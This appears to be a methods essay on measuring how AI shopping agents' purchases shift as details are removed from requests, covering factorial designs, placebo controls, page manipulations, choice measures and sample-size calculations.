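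The agent still buys four black Lorvane pairs for every black Tesbrik pair, so its preference between the two brands may not have changed. Once white became acceptable, the agent might have chosen the white Tesbrik pair because it had a badge rather than because of its brand. Moving the badge to the white Lorvane pair would test this explanation.

If the black pairs had instead split 6 to 24, the agent might have compared the brands differently once the word "black" was gone. It may have taken "black" as a sign that the user wants a conservative brand. But the white Tesbrik pair could also have taken purchases unevenly from the two black pairs, so a changed ratio justifies further investigation but doesn't prove that the agent inferred something about the user. With only 30 purchases of black pairs left, chance could also shift the ratio considerably.

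Removing one attribute at a time from a full request can't reveal this kind of spill-over. When the researcher deletes "black" from "Buy black over-ear Lorvane headphones with at least 4.5 stars", the brand is still fixed, so buying a Tesbrik pair would be a mistake. To find spill-over from colour to brand, the researcher needs two requests that both leave the brand open and differ in whether they mention colour.

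It helps to record every attribute of each purchase and make a grid, with a row for each deleted constraint and a column for each product attribute. In the row for the deleted colour constraint, the colour column shows the direct effect, and the other columns show the spill-over.

### Eight requests instead of sixteen

Box and Hunter's method makes it possible to test four constraints with half of the combinations. Add C ("black") and F ("over-ear") to R and U, and suppose that neither C nor F affects whether the agent buys a $90 pair. The researcher first writes out all eight combinations of three constraints, and then includes the fourth whenever the request contains an odd number of the other three. This leaves the requests with zero, two or four constraints:

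| Constraints in the request | Share buying a $90 pair |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| R and U | 100% |
| R and C | 100% |
| R and F | 100% |
| U and C | 90% |
| U and F | 90% |
| C and F | 30% |
| R, U, C and F | 100% |

The four requests with R average 100% and the four without it average 60%, so the estimated effect of R is 40 points. The same calculation gives 30 points for U and 0 for C and F. All four estimates are correct, even though they use half as many requests.

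However, a researcher with only these eight requests can't tell whether the rating masks the studio work or the colour interacts with the fit. To estimate the interaction between R and U, the researcher compares the requests that contain both or neither (an average of 65%) with the requests that contain exactly one (95%). The difference is −30 points, using Box and Hunter's definition. But every request in the table that contains both or neither of R and U also contains both or neither of C and F, so the calculation for C and F uses the same numbers and also gives −30.

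Statisticians call two effects aliases when they share one calculation. Running the other eight requests, which have one or three constraints, would separate them. In that half, the calculation gives −30 for R and U but +30 for C and F. Averaging the two halves gives −30 for R and U, and 0 for C and F.

Each constraint's effect is also aliased with the interaction among the other three constraints. Box and Hunter argue that such three-way interactions are often small enough to ignore, but that may not be true for an agent. Suppose an agent opens a product's details page only when the request has at least three constraints. In this half, only the full request meets that condition, and the estimated effect of each constraint is 25 percentage points. Using all 16 requests, the effect is 37.5 points.

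It isn't clear how common such interactions are. The largest one in *More Is Not Always Better* was among tool use, structured reasoning and reflection, which together scored 17.5 points more than their separate and paired effects predicted. The uncertainty range for that estimate was 0.4 to 35.2 points, and the same interaction was only about 1 point on a set of maths problems.

Smaller fractions carry a greater risk of crediting an effect to the wrong attribute. With R, U and C, a researcher could use four requests: R alone, U alone, C alone and all three together. The shares would be 100%, 90%, 30% and 100%. The two requests with C average 65% and the two without it average 95%, so mentioning black would seem to make the agent 30 points less likely to buy a $90 pair. Colour has no effect in this example. The whole −30 comes from the interaction between R and U, which is aliased with C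 in this design.

Box and Hunter classify designs by resolution, which describes how badly they mix effects:

| Resolution | Example | What the design mixes |
|---|---|---|
| III | Three constraints in four requests | Single effects with interactions between pairs |
| IV | Four constraints in eight requests | Pairs with other pairs, and single effects with three-way interactions |
| V | Five constraints in 16 requests | Pairs with three-way interactions |

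Masking is an interaction between two constraints, so a resolution III design is a poor choice for crediting changes on a ladder. It can still be useful for screening many constraints when the researcher expects only a few to matter. For instance, a researcher can screen seven constraints with eight requests, then test the promising ones properly. *TCARD* (2026) develops nearly balanced designs for screening the parts of a prompt when each prompt can contain only a limited number of them, since models can perform poorly when given too many instructions at once.

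### Which design to use

| Purpose | Design | Requests for four constraints |
|---|---|---|
| See what happens when a user forgets one detail | Leave-one-out removal | 5 |
| Find which single detail helps a bare goal most | Add-one-in | 5 |
| Follow one realistic path from specific to vague | Cumulative ladder | 5 |
| Estimate average effects on a small budget | Balanced half | 8 |
| Look for masking on a moderate budget | Leave-one-out and add-one-in together | 10 |
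| Credit each constraint and measure interactions | Every combination | 16 |

For five constraints, the 16 requests of a resolution V design are a good substitute for all 32. With ten or more constraints, the researcher can screen them using a small fraction of the possible requests or choose constraints at random for each run.

Statisticians have long criticised experiments that change one thing at a time. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric argument against them. The possible settings of ten numerical inputs form a ten-dimensional cube. Changing one input at a time from the centre never leaves the ball that fits inside the cube. This ball fills about 0.25% of the cube's volume, and Saltelli (2016) concludes that such an analysis leaves the other 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. A later review, *Why so many published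 sensitivity analyses are false*, found that 42% of the highly cited papers it examined didn't explore the combinations properly.

The argument also applies to a ladder, even though each constraint is either present or absent. With ten constraints, leave-one-out removal tests 11 of the 1,024 possible requests. But an untested request matters only if the researcher wants to draw conclusions about it. For example, a company that asks customers for four details may want to know what happens when someone skips one. Leave-one-out removal tests this directly, so the company doesn't need to test the bare goal. However, a zero effect doesn't prove that the agent ignores the detail.

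*On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* recommends factorial designs for testing the optional parts of prompts, partly because they use runs more efficiently. Suppose a researcher has 1,600 runs to test four constraints. Testing every combination takes 16 requests with 100 runs each, and the average effect of each constraint is estimated by comparing 800 runs with 800. Leave-one-out removal takes five requests with 320 runs each, so each effect is estimated by comparing 320 runs with 320. If the outcome is equally variable under every request, leave-one-out removal would need 4,000 runs for the same precision.

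The saving is even larger in medicine, where each run requires a patient. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes a depression trial that needed 632 participants to detect small effects of seven parts of a treatment. Seven separate experiments with the same precision would need about 4,400.

The saving applies only to averages, though. Estimating the effect of deleting "black" from the full request, while keeping the other three constraints, still uses only two of the 16 requests, with 100 runs each. A researcher who cares mainly about that effect should give those two requests more runs.

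*Design of Experiments with Multiple Independent Variables* (Collins, Dziak and Li, 2009) treats the choice between a complete and a reduced design as a question of managing resources. With four constraints, a complete design needs 16 requests. A template can generate them all with no extra work, so the main expense is running the agent in the simulated shop. That favours the complete design.

If even 16 requests are too many, the researcher can start with the ten needed for both leave-one-out removal and add-one-in: the full request, the bare goal, and the eight requests with one or three constraints. If deleting a constraint from the full request has about the same effect as adding it to the bare goal, there is no obvious sign of masking. If the two effects differ, as they do for R and U, the researcher can complete the factorial by running the six requests with two constraints. The researcher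 should also rerun some of the first ten requests alongside the new ones, in case the model has changed since.

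## How are other explanations of a change in choice ruled out?

Deleting "black" from a request removes a restriction on colour, but it also shortens the request, shifts the position of later words and leaves colour unmentioned. Researchers can separate these effects by repeating the deletion in requests that are worded differently and by deleting a word that doesn't restrict the choice. They can find out where the agent's default choice comes from by telling it that any colour is fine or by changing the page.

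| Possible reason for the change | Control |
|---|---|
| The agent reacts oddly to one particular sentence | Use several paraphrases of every request |
| The request is shorter | Replace the constraint with neutral filler of equal length |
| Another constraint now comes first | Vary the order of the constraints |
| The request contains one detail fewer | Delete a constraint that every product already meets |
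| The request no longer mentions colour | Say that any colour is fine |

### How much wording matters

In 2023, Sclar, Choi and colleagues were already measuring how language models respond to features of a prompt that shouldn't matter, such as its formatting. Those models are long out of date, but later tests still find effects of wording.

Wharton's *Research and Insights*, a collection of summaries from the business school's AI lab, describes an experiment in which researchers offered to tip models or threatened them. Neither approach significantly improved results on difficult benchmarks. Results on individual questions sometimes changed dramatically, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict which questions would be affected.

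A ladder run in a single shop is more like one of those questions than a whole benchmark. If a phrase raises the result by 20 points on half the questions and lowers it by 20 on the other half, the benchmark average doesn't change, but an experimenter whose shop sells only headphones will see only one of the two changes. So it helps to repeat the ladder with other products, such as kettles or backpacks.

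An AI system's recommendations can vary even when the wording of the prompt stays the same. *AI brand or product recommendations are extremely inconsistent* (Neerman, 2026) reports on a test by the research firm SparkToro with 600 volunteers and nearly 3,000 prompts. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI almost never produced the same list of recommendations twice. A single pick from a saved page should vary less, because a list of several brands can differ in more ways. Even so, *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product advice from AI systems, recommends sampling repeated responses. A researcher who compares two paraphrases needs to know how much the results differ when the same paraphrase is run twice.

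A few words can matter a great deal when they suggest what the user is after. In November 2026, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks sent nine models shopping for Christmas presents. As Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* describes, each shelf had ten listings, and one was an obvious fake with a perfect rating, tens of thousands of reviews and a price far below the others. Every request set a budget, but the rest of the wording varied:

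| What the request asked for | Runs in which the agent bought the fake |
|---|---|
| No preference | 19% |
| The very best | 40% |
| The best value | 53% |

The fake had the highest rating and the lowest price on its shelf, so judged by rating and price it was the best choice under all three requests. Changing the wording still changed how often it was bought by up to 34 percentage points. An experimenter who wrote "Find the best headphones" on one rung and "Buy headphones" on the next could easily mistake the effect of "best" for the effect of a missing constraint. The averages also hide large differences between models. Claude Opus never bought the fake in 360 runs, whatever the wording.

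### Paraphrases, filler and order

Each paraphrase should have the same slots, so that the researcher can delete a constraint from all of them by the same rule. "Buy [colour] [fit] headphones", "Please order [colour] [fit] headphones for me" and "I need [colour] [fit] headphones, so choose a pair and buy it" would work. Every rung needs the same set of paraphrases. If only the vague requests began with "Grab me some", which suggests haste, they would differ from the specific requests in tone as well as in the missing constraint.

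Suppose deleting "black" lowers purchases of $90 pairs by 24 points when the request begins with "Buy" and by 4 points when it begins with "I need". The researcher should calculate the change within each paraphrase, then report the average and the spread. If one sentence accounts for most of the effect, the result applies only to that sentence.

Adding filler to the shorter requests keeps the length constant. The full headphone request has ten words and the bare goal has two, so the researcher could add eight words to the bare goal, such as "I am sending this request from my phone". But an agent might infer from this sentence that the user listens on the move, and so buy an in-ear pair. Neutral filler is hard to write, so a reasonable check is to try two or three unrelated fillers on the same request. If they lead to different purchases, at least one of them is affecting the choice through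 something other than its length.

Filler becomes more necessary as more text is removed. In *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), a model chooses from a numbered list, with a user's shopping request from an online forum in one prompt and without it in another. A forum post can run to several paragraphs, so removing it changes the length of the prompt far more than deleting "black" does.

Order needs its own control because deleting the first constraint moves the second into first place. Li and colleagues found that agents tended to follow whichever preference came first. *MemComposer* (2026), which describes a system that selects and orders an agent's memories of earlier tasks, reports a more extreme case. With the same five memories, an agent handling a customer's return succeeded in all four trials with one order and in none of four with another. If order had no effect, the four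 successes would all fall under the same order about 3% of the time. But this is a single case, and the researchers may have chosen it because it was striking.

Reordering adjectives can make a request sound odd, as in "Buy Lorvane over-ear black headphones." A list such as "Buy headphones: black, over-ear, Lorvane, at least 4.5 stars" avoids this problem. The researcher can then rotate the list to make four versions, each starting with a different constraint. This balances the order in the full request, but not in the shortened one. When "black" is removed, "over-ear" comes first in two of the four versions, because it moves up in the version that started with "black."

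Using all 24 possible orders, or drawing a random order for every run, fixes this imbalance. Each of the three remaining constraints then comes first a third of the time, up from a quarter in the full request, because fewer constraints remain. The only way to keep this share at a quarter is to replace "black" in the list with an item that doesn't exclude any product.

### A placebo deletion

A placebo constraint is one that every product already meets. Suppose all 16 pairs in the headphone shop are wireless and every listing mentions it. Deleting "wireless" from a request makes it one word shorter and less detailed but leaves the admissible set unchanged.

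The researcher runs three requests and records how often the agent buys a $90 pair:

| Request | Share buying a $90 pair |
|---|---|
| Buy black wireless over-ear headphones | 64% |
| Buy wireless over-ear headphones | 40% |
| Buy black over-ear headphones | 54% |

Deleting "black" lowers the share by 24 points, which might suggest that the agent associates black headphones with quality. But deleting "wireless" lowers it by 10 points, even though it changes nothing about which pairs qualify. Perhaps the agent takes a detailed request as a sign of a demanding customer. Subtracting the placebo shift leaves 14 points for the colour:

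(40 − 64) − (54 − 64) = 40 − 54 = −14

The 64% cancels out, so the answer is the difference between the results for the two shortened requests, which each have four words and mention two details. The longest request is still worth running to measure how large the side effects are. With 100 runs per request, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so the researcher would need more runs to be confident that colour has an effect.

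The subtraction assumes that deleting "wireless" has the same side effects as deleting "black". This might be wrong, because an agent could take "wireless" as a sign that the user wants recent technology and spend more for that reason. Deleting the word would then lower spending by itself, and the researcher would subtract too much from the measured effect of the colour. The researcher can try other placebos, such as "new" or "boxed", if all the pairs are new and boxed. Shifts of 9, 10 and 11 points across the three placebos would support the assumption, while shifts of 2, 10 and 25 would count against it.

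It also assumes that the side effects add to the effect of the constraint. This assumption fails when the request already forces the outcome. If the request contains "black", a competent agent buys no white pairs, with or without "wireless", so the placebo shift in white purchases is zero however sensitive the agent is to wording. To test a white default, the researcher should delete the placebo from a request that leaves the colour open. If the agent buys white in 70% of runs with "Buy wireless over-ear headphones" and 66% with "Buy over-ear headphones", it still defaults to white after the wording changes.

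The system prompt can hide these effects too. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when agents should complete purchases on their own, tests paraphrases and placebos of a user's standing instruction. The study's usual system prompt pushes the agent to buy and describes the task as incomplete if the agent only recommends something. The paraphrase and placebo tests use a neutral prompt instead. This is sensible because an agent pushed to buy might do so regardless of the instruction, which would make every wording look equivalent.

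### Silence and "any colour is fine"

"Buy over-ear headphones" leaves open whether the user cares about colour, while "Buy over-ear headphones, any colour is fine" makes clear that they don't. An agent that buys white because it guesses that most people want white has much less reason to guess under the second request than under the first.

In Search Engine Journal's Shopify test, Claude Opus 5 justified choosing a medium roast by calling it a crowd-pleaser. Adding "any roast is fine" to the request would help test that explanation. If Opus spread its purchases over several roasts, the explanation would gain support. If it still nearly always picked the medium roast, the explanation would look less convincing, although a medium roast could still be the easiest choice to defend.

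The extra phrase brings its own complications. It lengthens the request, mentions colour and makes the user sound easy-going. A matching placebo is "any packaging is fine", provided that all the pairs come in the same packaging. Suppose the results are:

| Request | Share buying white |
|---|---|
| Buy over-ear headphones | 70% |
| Buy over-ear headphones, any packaging is fine | 68% |
| Buy over-ear headphones, any colour is fine | 48% |

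The packaging phrase hardly changes the share, so the fall to 48% probably comes from what the user said about colour. An agent that had been guessing could produce this result, and so could one that reads "any colour" as an invitation to vary its choices. If the packaging phrase had also lowered the share to 48%, the easy-going tone would be a better explanation.

Researchers should publish the exact request, because a label such as "no preference" could mean that the request didn't mention preferences or that it said the shopper had none. In the Christmas experiment, the request with that label seems not to have mentioned them. A Russian report, *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), describes it as simply asking the models to choose a product, with no further preferences. An agent told explicitly that the shopper had no preference might have bought the fake more or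 less often than 19% of the time.

One of the two prompts in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* leaves out the user's request, which suggests a further comparison. In the headphone shop, the researcher could ask "Which of these headphones is best?" without mentioning a buyer. If the model still defaults to white, that choice is less likely to be a guess about a particular person, though the model may be judging "best" by what would suit an average buyer.

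### Changing the page along with the request

An agent's default choice may also come from the page. To test this, the researcher runs each request on two versions of the page that differ in one cue. If a white pair has an "Overall Pick" badge, the second version moves the badge to the matching black pair. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* provides a tool that makes this kind of change by intercepting a real web page and editing it before the agent sees it.

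If white's share falls from 70% to 25% when the badge moves, the agent was mostly responding to the badge. If white stays near 70%, the badge isn't the reason and a model prior is more likely. A fall to 45% suggests that both contribute. The agent could also avoid a badge. In *Research: Traditional Marketing Doesn't Work on AI Shopping Agents*, Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight promotional tactics on four models and found that scarcity cues and crossed-out prices had inconsistent or negative effects. So if white purchases rise after the white pair loses its badge, the agent would also be responding to the badge.

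The cue's effect has to be large enough to detect. When Manić removed the fake deals from the shelves, the listing with a 4.9-star rating got 78% of 2,915 purchases. Search Engine Journal reports that a listing with an award got only 25 purchases. Moving the award to another product on those shelves would probably have changed very little, but that wouldn't prove that awards have no effect on the models' choices. The higher rating on a rival listing may have masked the effect. In the headphone shop, the badge should therefore move between pairs of headphones with the same price and rating.

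To test whether the brand name affects the choice, the researcher swaps the names of a Lorvane pair and a Tesbrik pair that are otherwise alike. If the agent then buys whichever pair is called Lorvane, it is reacting to the name. If it keeps buying the same product, it is reacting to something else, such as the photo or the description. The name has to change everywhere, including in the reviews and on the photo, or the agent may notice the mismatch and avoid both pairs. Repeating the swap with real brands would show whether reputation also affects the choice.

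The effect of a vague request can depend heavily on the environment. Wadi and Ma tested eight models in Tool-Lab, a simulated shop where an agent has to request each piece of information separately. The agents chose between coffee products. Some goals clearly specified the lowest price per weight, while others were vaguer, and in half of the conditions each inspection carried a simulated cost of $10. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* gives the share of sessions in which the agents chose the lowest unit price:

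| Goal | Free inspection | $10 per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 94% | 83% |
| Vague | 89% | 29% |

Vague wording lowered the share by 5 points when inspection was free and by 54 points when it was costly. A researcher who tested only the free condition would have concluded that the wording hardly mattered. The result also shows why a model can buy something different without its preferences having changed. When the wording was vague and inspection was costly, the models often didn't request the package weight, which they needed to work out the unit price. The researchers had artificially split prices into separate fields for dollars and cents, but when they repeated part of the test with a single price field, models still sometimes skipped the weight.

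Crossing all 16 headphone requests with two badge pages and two brand arrangements would make 64 conditions. For a white default, six are enough to begin with: the silent request, its placebo version and "any colour is fine", each on both badge pages.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an agent buys white in 70% of runs when the request doesn't mention colour, and a white pair has the badge. The possible explanations predict different results:

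| Explanation | New paraphrase or placebo deletion | "Any colour is fine" | Badge moves to a black pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the wording | White's share changes | Could change either way | Little change |
| Guess about the user | Little change | White's share falls | Little change |
| Response to the badge | Little change | Little change | White's share falls |
| Model prior | Little change | Little change | Little change |

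The last row is the hardest to establish because it predicts no change. White would also stay at 70% if the agent were responding to a cue that the researcher hadn't changed, such as a clearer photo of the white pair. Shuffling the positions and swapping the photos would rule out two such cues, but there may be others. An agent might also keep guessing that people like white after the user has said that any colour is fine, since choosing white would do no harm.

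White's share might fall both when the user accepts any colour and when the badge moves. One possible explanation is that the agent treats the badge as evidence of what most people want, and ignores it once the user says any colour is fine. The six conditions can test this. If the badge attracts purchases under the silent request but not under "any colour is fine", the agent was probably using it to guess what the user wanted. If the badge attracts purchases equally under both, the agent more likely treats it as a sign of quality, and the effect of "any colour is fine" needs a separate explanation.

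## What is measured, and how many runs are needed?

The main measure is the share of runs in which the agent buys each colour, brand, fit or tier, compared with the share that random picks would produce. Distinguishing a 30% share from a 45% share takes about 160 independent runs per request. Runs that end in a question, a refusal or a failure also count as results, because leaving them out can make choices appear to change when they haven't, or hide a real change.

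### Five measures

Suppose an agent receives "Buy black over-ear Lorvane headphones" 100 times and the same request without "black" 100 times:

| Over-ear Lorvane pair | Purchases with "black" | Purchases without "black" |
|---|---|---|
| Black, $40 | 60 | 54 |
| Black, $90 | 40 | 36 |
| White, $40 | 0 | 6 |
| White, $90 | 0 | 4 |

An attribute level's share is the number of purchases with that level divided by the total number of purchases. Black's share falls from 100% to 90%, and the share of $90 pairs stays at 40%.

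Total variation distance measures how far the whole pattern of purchases moves. If P(x) is product x's share under one request and Q(x) its share under the other, the distance is:

½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)| = ½ × (0.06 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.10

So ten purchases in every 100 would have to change for the two patterns to match.

Entropy measures variety in bits:

−Σ P(x) × log₂ P(x)

The Shannon entropy of the agent's purchases is zero if it always buys the same product, and log₂(k) if it spreads its purchases evenly over k products. Here the entropy rises from 0.97 to 1.44 bits.

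The price percentile of a purchase is the percentage of admissible products that cost less, plus half the percentage that cost the same. A $40 pair scores 25 and a $90 pair scores 75, so the average is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 75 = 45 under both requests. If the request says "at least 4.5 stars", every admissible pair costs $90, and a percentile based on the whole shop instead of the admissible set would make an agent that followed the request seem to prefer expensive products.

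The last measure is the share of purchases that meet every stated constraint, which is 100% for both requests. If four of the first 100 purchases had been Tesbrik pairs, the share would have been 96%. This share tends to rise as the request gets vaguer, even if the agent is no more careful. An agent that picked at random from all 16 pairs would satisfy the first request 12.5% of the time, the second 25% of the time and "Buy headphones" every time.

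### What random picks would look like

A vaguer request admits more products, so even random picks spread out. For the two requests above, picking at random from the admissible set would give these results:

| Measure | Agent | Random picks |
|---|---|---|
| Black's share without "black" | 90% | 50% |
| Distance between the two requests | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rise in entropy | 0.47 bits | 1 bit |

The agent's default for black is therefore 40 points above chance. Its purchases became more varied, but random picks would have increased variety more, so we can't infer its preferences from that increase alone. A large distance doesn't show a preference either, since random picks move five times as far as this agent's purchases.

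The chance benchmark depends on the stock. If three-quarters of the admissible pairs were black, random picks would be black 75% of the time, and a 90% share of black picks would be only 15 points above chance.

Chance alone can also produce a distance. Two sets of 100 random picks from the same 16 headphones would differ by about 0.22 on average. To allow for this, the researcher can shuffle the request labels among the runs many times, recalculate the distance each time, and check whether the real distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

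### When to use a choice model

Simple shares are enough when every request comes with the same products in balanced positions. They also work with two products, where chance is 50%. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* combined 50 product pairs with ten kinds of nudge, and applied each nudge to the first product, the second or neither. The change in a product's share when it receives the nudge can be interpreted directly.

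A choice model is more useful when prices, ratings and badges vary from page to page, as they did in the 500 random pages per category of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* Its conditional logit turns the products' scores into probabilities:

probability of buying product j = exp(score of j) ÷ Σ exp(score of each product on the page)

For a ladder, each attribute needs a weight and a rung term:

score = Σ (βₐ + δₐ × D) × xₐ

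Here xₐ is the product's value on attribute a, and βₐ is the weight the agent puts on that attribute under the more specific request. D is 1 for the vaguer request and 0 otherwise, so δₐ is the change in that weight when the request is vaguer.

Suppose $90 pairs make up 40% of purchases when the request is "Buy over-ear headphones" and 25% when it is "Buy headphones". Each tier contains half of the products, so the weight on the upper tier is ln(40/60) = −0.41 under the first request and ln(25/75) = −1.10 under the second. The rung term is the difference, −0.69. Since e^−0.69 is about 0.5, deleting "over-ear" halves the odds of buying a $90 pair.

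The model provides no information beyond the shares in this example. It also can't separate the effect of price from that of rating in this shop. If the researcher varied price and rating independently across pages, the model could estimate a weight and a rung term for each.

*Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), which gave models photographs of shop shelves, shows how strongly a request can affect the price weight. When the prompt didn't mention prices, the commercially hosted models chose by product, although they could read a product's price on 99% to 100% of shelves. When the prompt described a shopper on a budget, a product's share fell each time its price rose. The price term showed no clear effect when it was fitted to shelves without price tags, using the prices the tags would have shown, so it wasn't picking up the effect of position.

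There are some pitfalls in comparing weights between rungs:

- If the request says "black" and the agent never buys white, the estimated weight on colour grows without limit. The researcher should include only admissible products in the model and analyse mistakes separately.
- If every weight shrinks by half, the agent may simply have become less consistent. A change in the ratio of two weights, such as rating to price, is better evidence that its priorities have changed.
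- The model assumes that a newly admissible product takes purchases from the others in proportion to their shares. A white Tesbrik pair that mostly replaced the black Tesbrik pair would break this assumption.

### Runs that don't end in a purchase

An agent may ask the user a question, refuse the task or fail, for example by running out of steps. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) counts several of these separately, including unnecessary questions, missing questions and refusals to shop. A ladder experiment also needs separate counts, but the researcher doesn't have to decide whether a question was necessary.

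Analysing only completed purchases can mislead in either direction. Here are two invented agents, with 100 runs per request:

| Agent and request | $40 pair | $90 pair | No purchase | $90 share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, specific | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Agent A, vague | 50 | 20 | 30 questions | 29% |
| Agent B, specific | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Agent B, vague | 20 | 30 | 50 failures | 60% |

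Agent A may seem thriftier only because it started asking before buying expensive headphones. Suppose it still leaned towards a $90 pair in half of the vague runs, but in 30 of those runs it stopped to ask whether the user would pay that much. It would then have bought fewer expensive pairs without buying any more cheap ones.

Agent B's preference may have shifted even though it seems unchanged, because the failed runs could hide the shift. If it kept looking for a cheaper pair in all 50 of them until it ran out of steps, then it favored the $90 pair in only 30 of 100 runs, half as many as before.

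The researcher usually can't see what the agent would have bought, but can calculate the limits. Agent A's share would be 20% if none of its 30 questions would have led to a $90 purchase, and 50% if all of them would have. That range includes the original 50%, so the purchases alone don't establish a change in taste. For agent B, the range is 30% to 80%.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) first analyzes whether runs succeed, then analyzes the scores of the successful runs. A ladder experiment can likewise analyze the purchase rate first and the choice of product second. The purchase rate shows how many runs are missing from the product analysis, but that analysis still describes only the runs that ended in a purchase.

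Another option is to count failures as wrong answers, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) does in tests of factual questions. That works for measuring accuracy, but in a choice experiment a failed run is neither a black purchase nor a white one, so it needs its own category.

### When do agents ask?

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, tested nine models on 74 computer tasks. A language model played 44 invented users, who put the original instructions into their own words and often left out requirements or added new ones. The agents could ask these users questions. The table shows how often five of the models did so:

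| Model | Runs with a question, information tasks | Runs with a question, action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.8% | 49.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 1.3% | 2.8% |

The action tasks, such as booking a stay or sending an email, are closer to shopping, but some users had asked to review the result before the agent acted. Across the models, agents asked these users a question in 78% of runs, mostly to confirm, and asked one in 16% of runs where the user told them to act. "Buy headphones" is an instruction to act, so the 16% figure is probably the better guide for a ladder.

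Only 24% of the 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about one the user had already stated and the rest were about neither. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question hardly changed its average score on the users' requests, which went from 43.4% to 42.1%. Part of the reason is that 78% of the simulated users' answers in the main experiment added details that weren't in the task.

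An ask rate for vague requests means little without the rate for complete ones. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* removed attributes from half of its WebShop requests and told agents to ask when a request seemed incomplete. GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on 82.9% of the shortened requests, and GPT-5.1 on only 10.5%. GPT-5.1 also judged poorly when to ask, since nearly three-quarters of the requests it questioned were complete. Training can raise the ask rate, and *CLEAT* (2026) reports an agent that asks for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. It also finds that methods with similar ask rates can differ greatly in how well they judge when to ask.

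A researcher has to decide in advance what happens when the agent asks a question. The simplest option is to end the run and record the question. A fixed reply such as "Please choose for me" lets the agent finish, but the agent also learns from it that the user has no strong preference, so purchases made after that reply belong in a separate column. A simulated user who improvises could restore the deleted constraint or invent a new one.

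### How many runs?

Power is the probability that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if it exists. To tell shares p₁ and p₂ apart with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each request needs about this many independent runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For 30% and 45%, this is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2475) ÷ 0.0225, or about 160. Smaller differences need many more runs:

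| Shares to tell apart | Runs per request |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 40 |
| 30% and 45% | 160 |
| 30% and 40% | 354 |
| 30% and 35% | 1,374 |

With 100 runs per request, an experiment would detect the difference between 30% and 45% only about 60% of the time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can do this calculation and simulate cases where the two sets of results are correlated.

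Such correlation helps if both requests are run on the same shuffled pages. A page with an attractive $90 pair at the top may raise $90 purchases under both requests, and subtracting one result from the other on each page removes that shared effect. With a correlation of 0.5 and equal variances, pairing halves the variance of the difference, so running both requests on about 80 pages would give the same precision as 160 unpaired runs per request.

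Lowering the temperature isn't a good way to save runs because it changes the behaviour under study, as Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If a model would name a white pair in 55% of its one-word answers, it would name white every time at a temperature of 0, making a slight preference look absolute.

### Why more runs don't replace more tasks

More runs in the headphone shop don't show whether the agent behaves the same way with kettles. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (2026) acknowledges this limit in one of its tests, which used only 12 distinct prompts across 1,200 calls to each model.

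The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the fraction of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If each task has R runs, treating all the runs as independent understates the variance of the average by a factor of 1 + (R − 1) × ρ. For example, with ten tasks, 16 runs per task and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 5.5, so the 160 runs provide about as much information about shopping in general as 29 independent runs.

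Measured values of ρ vary widely. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, found values between 0.27 and 0.31 for task completion. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a median of 0.74 when models attempted 99 coding problems five times each. At that value, the 160 runs would give about as much information as 13 independent ones. For the median model in that study, running each problem unlimited times instead of once would have narrowed the margin of error for new problems by only 14%.

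A fixed number of runs is therefore better spread over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 runs when results vary much more between tasks than between repeats of the same task. Running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each.

An advantage of a ladder is that every task receives both requests, so it doesn't matter that agents buy more expensive kettles than headphones. Only differences in the effect of deleting a constraint matter. To group the errors by task, the researcher calculates the change in share for each task, averages the changes, and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. If the changes have a true standard deviation of 20 points, ten tasks give a standard error of at least 6.3 points, however many times the agent repeats them.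 Forty tasks reduce that minimum to 3.2 points.

Ignoring the groups can greatly understate the standard error. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that it tripled after grouping the questions by passage. Lin (2025) warns in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that common corrections for grouping can still understate uncertainty with fewer than about 20 groups. So a ladder built on five products is better presented as five case studies than as evidence about shopping agents in general.

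### Many comparisons and a fixed plan

Deleting four constraints one at a time and checking four product attributes after each deletion gives 16 tests. If no deletion had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 56% chance that at least one test came out significant at the 5% level.

Lin recommends choosing a few main tests in advance and applying Holm's correction to them. The method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For example, if the p-values for deleting the rating, colour, brand and fit are 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two pass but the third exceeds its threshold of 0.025. Only deleting the rating and deleting the colour then have significant effects.

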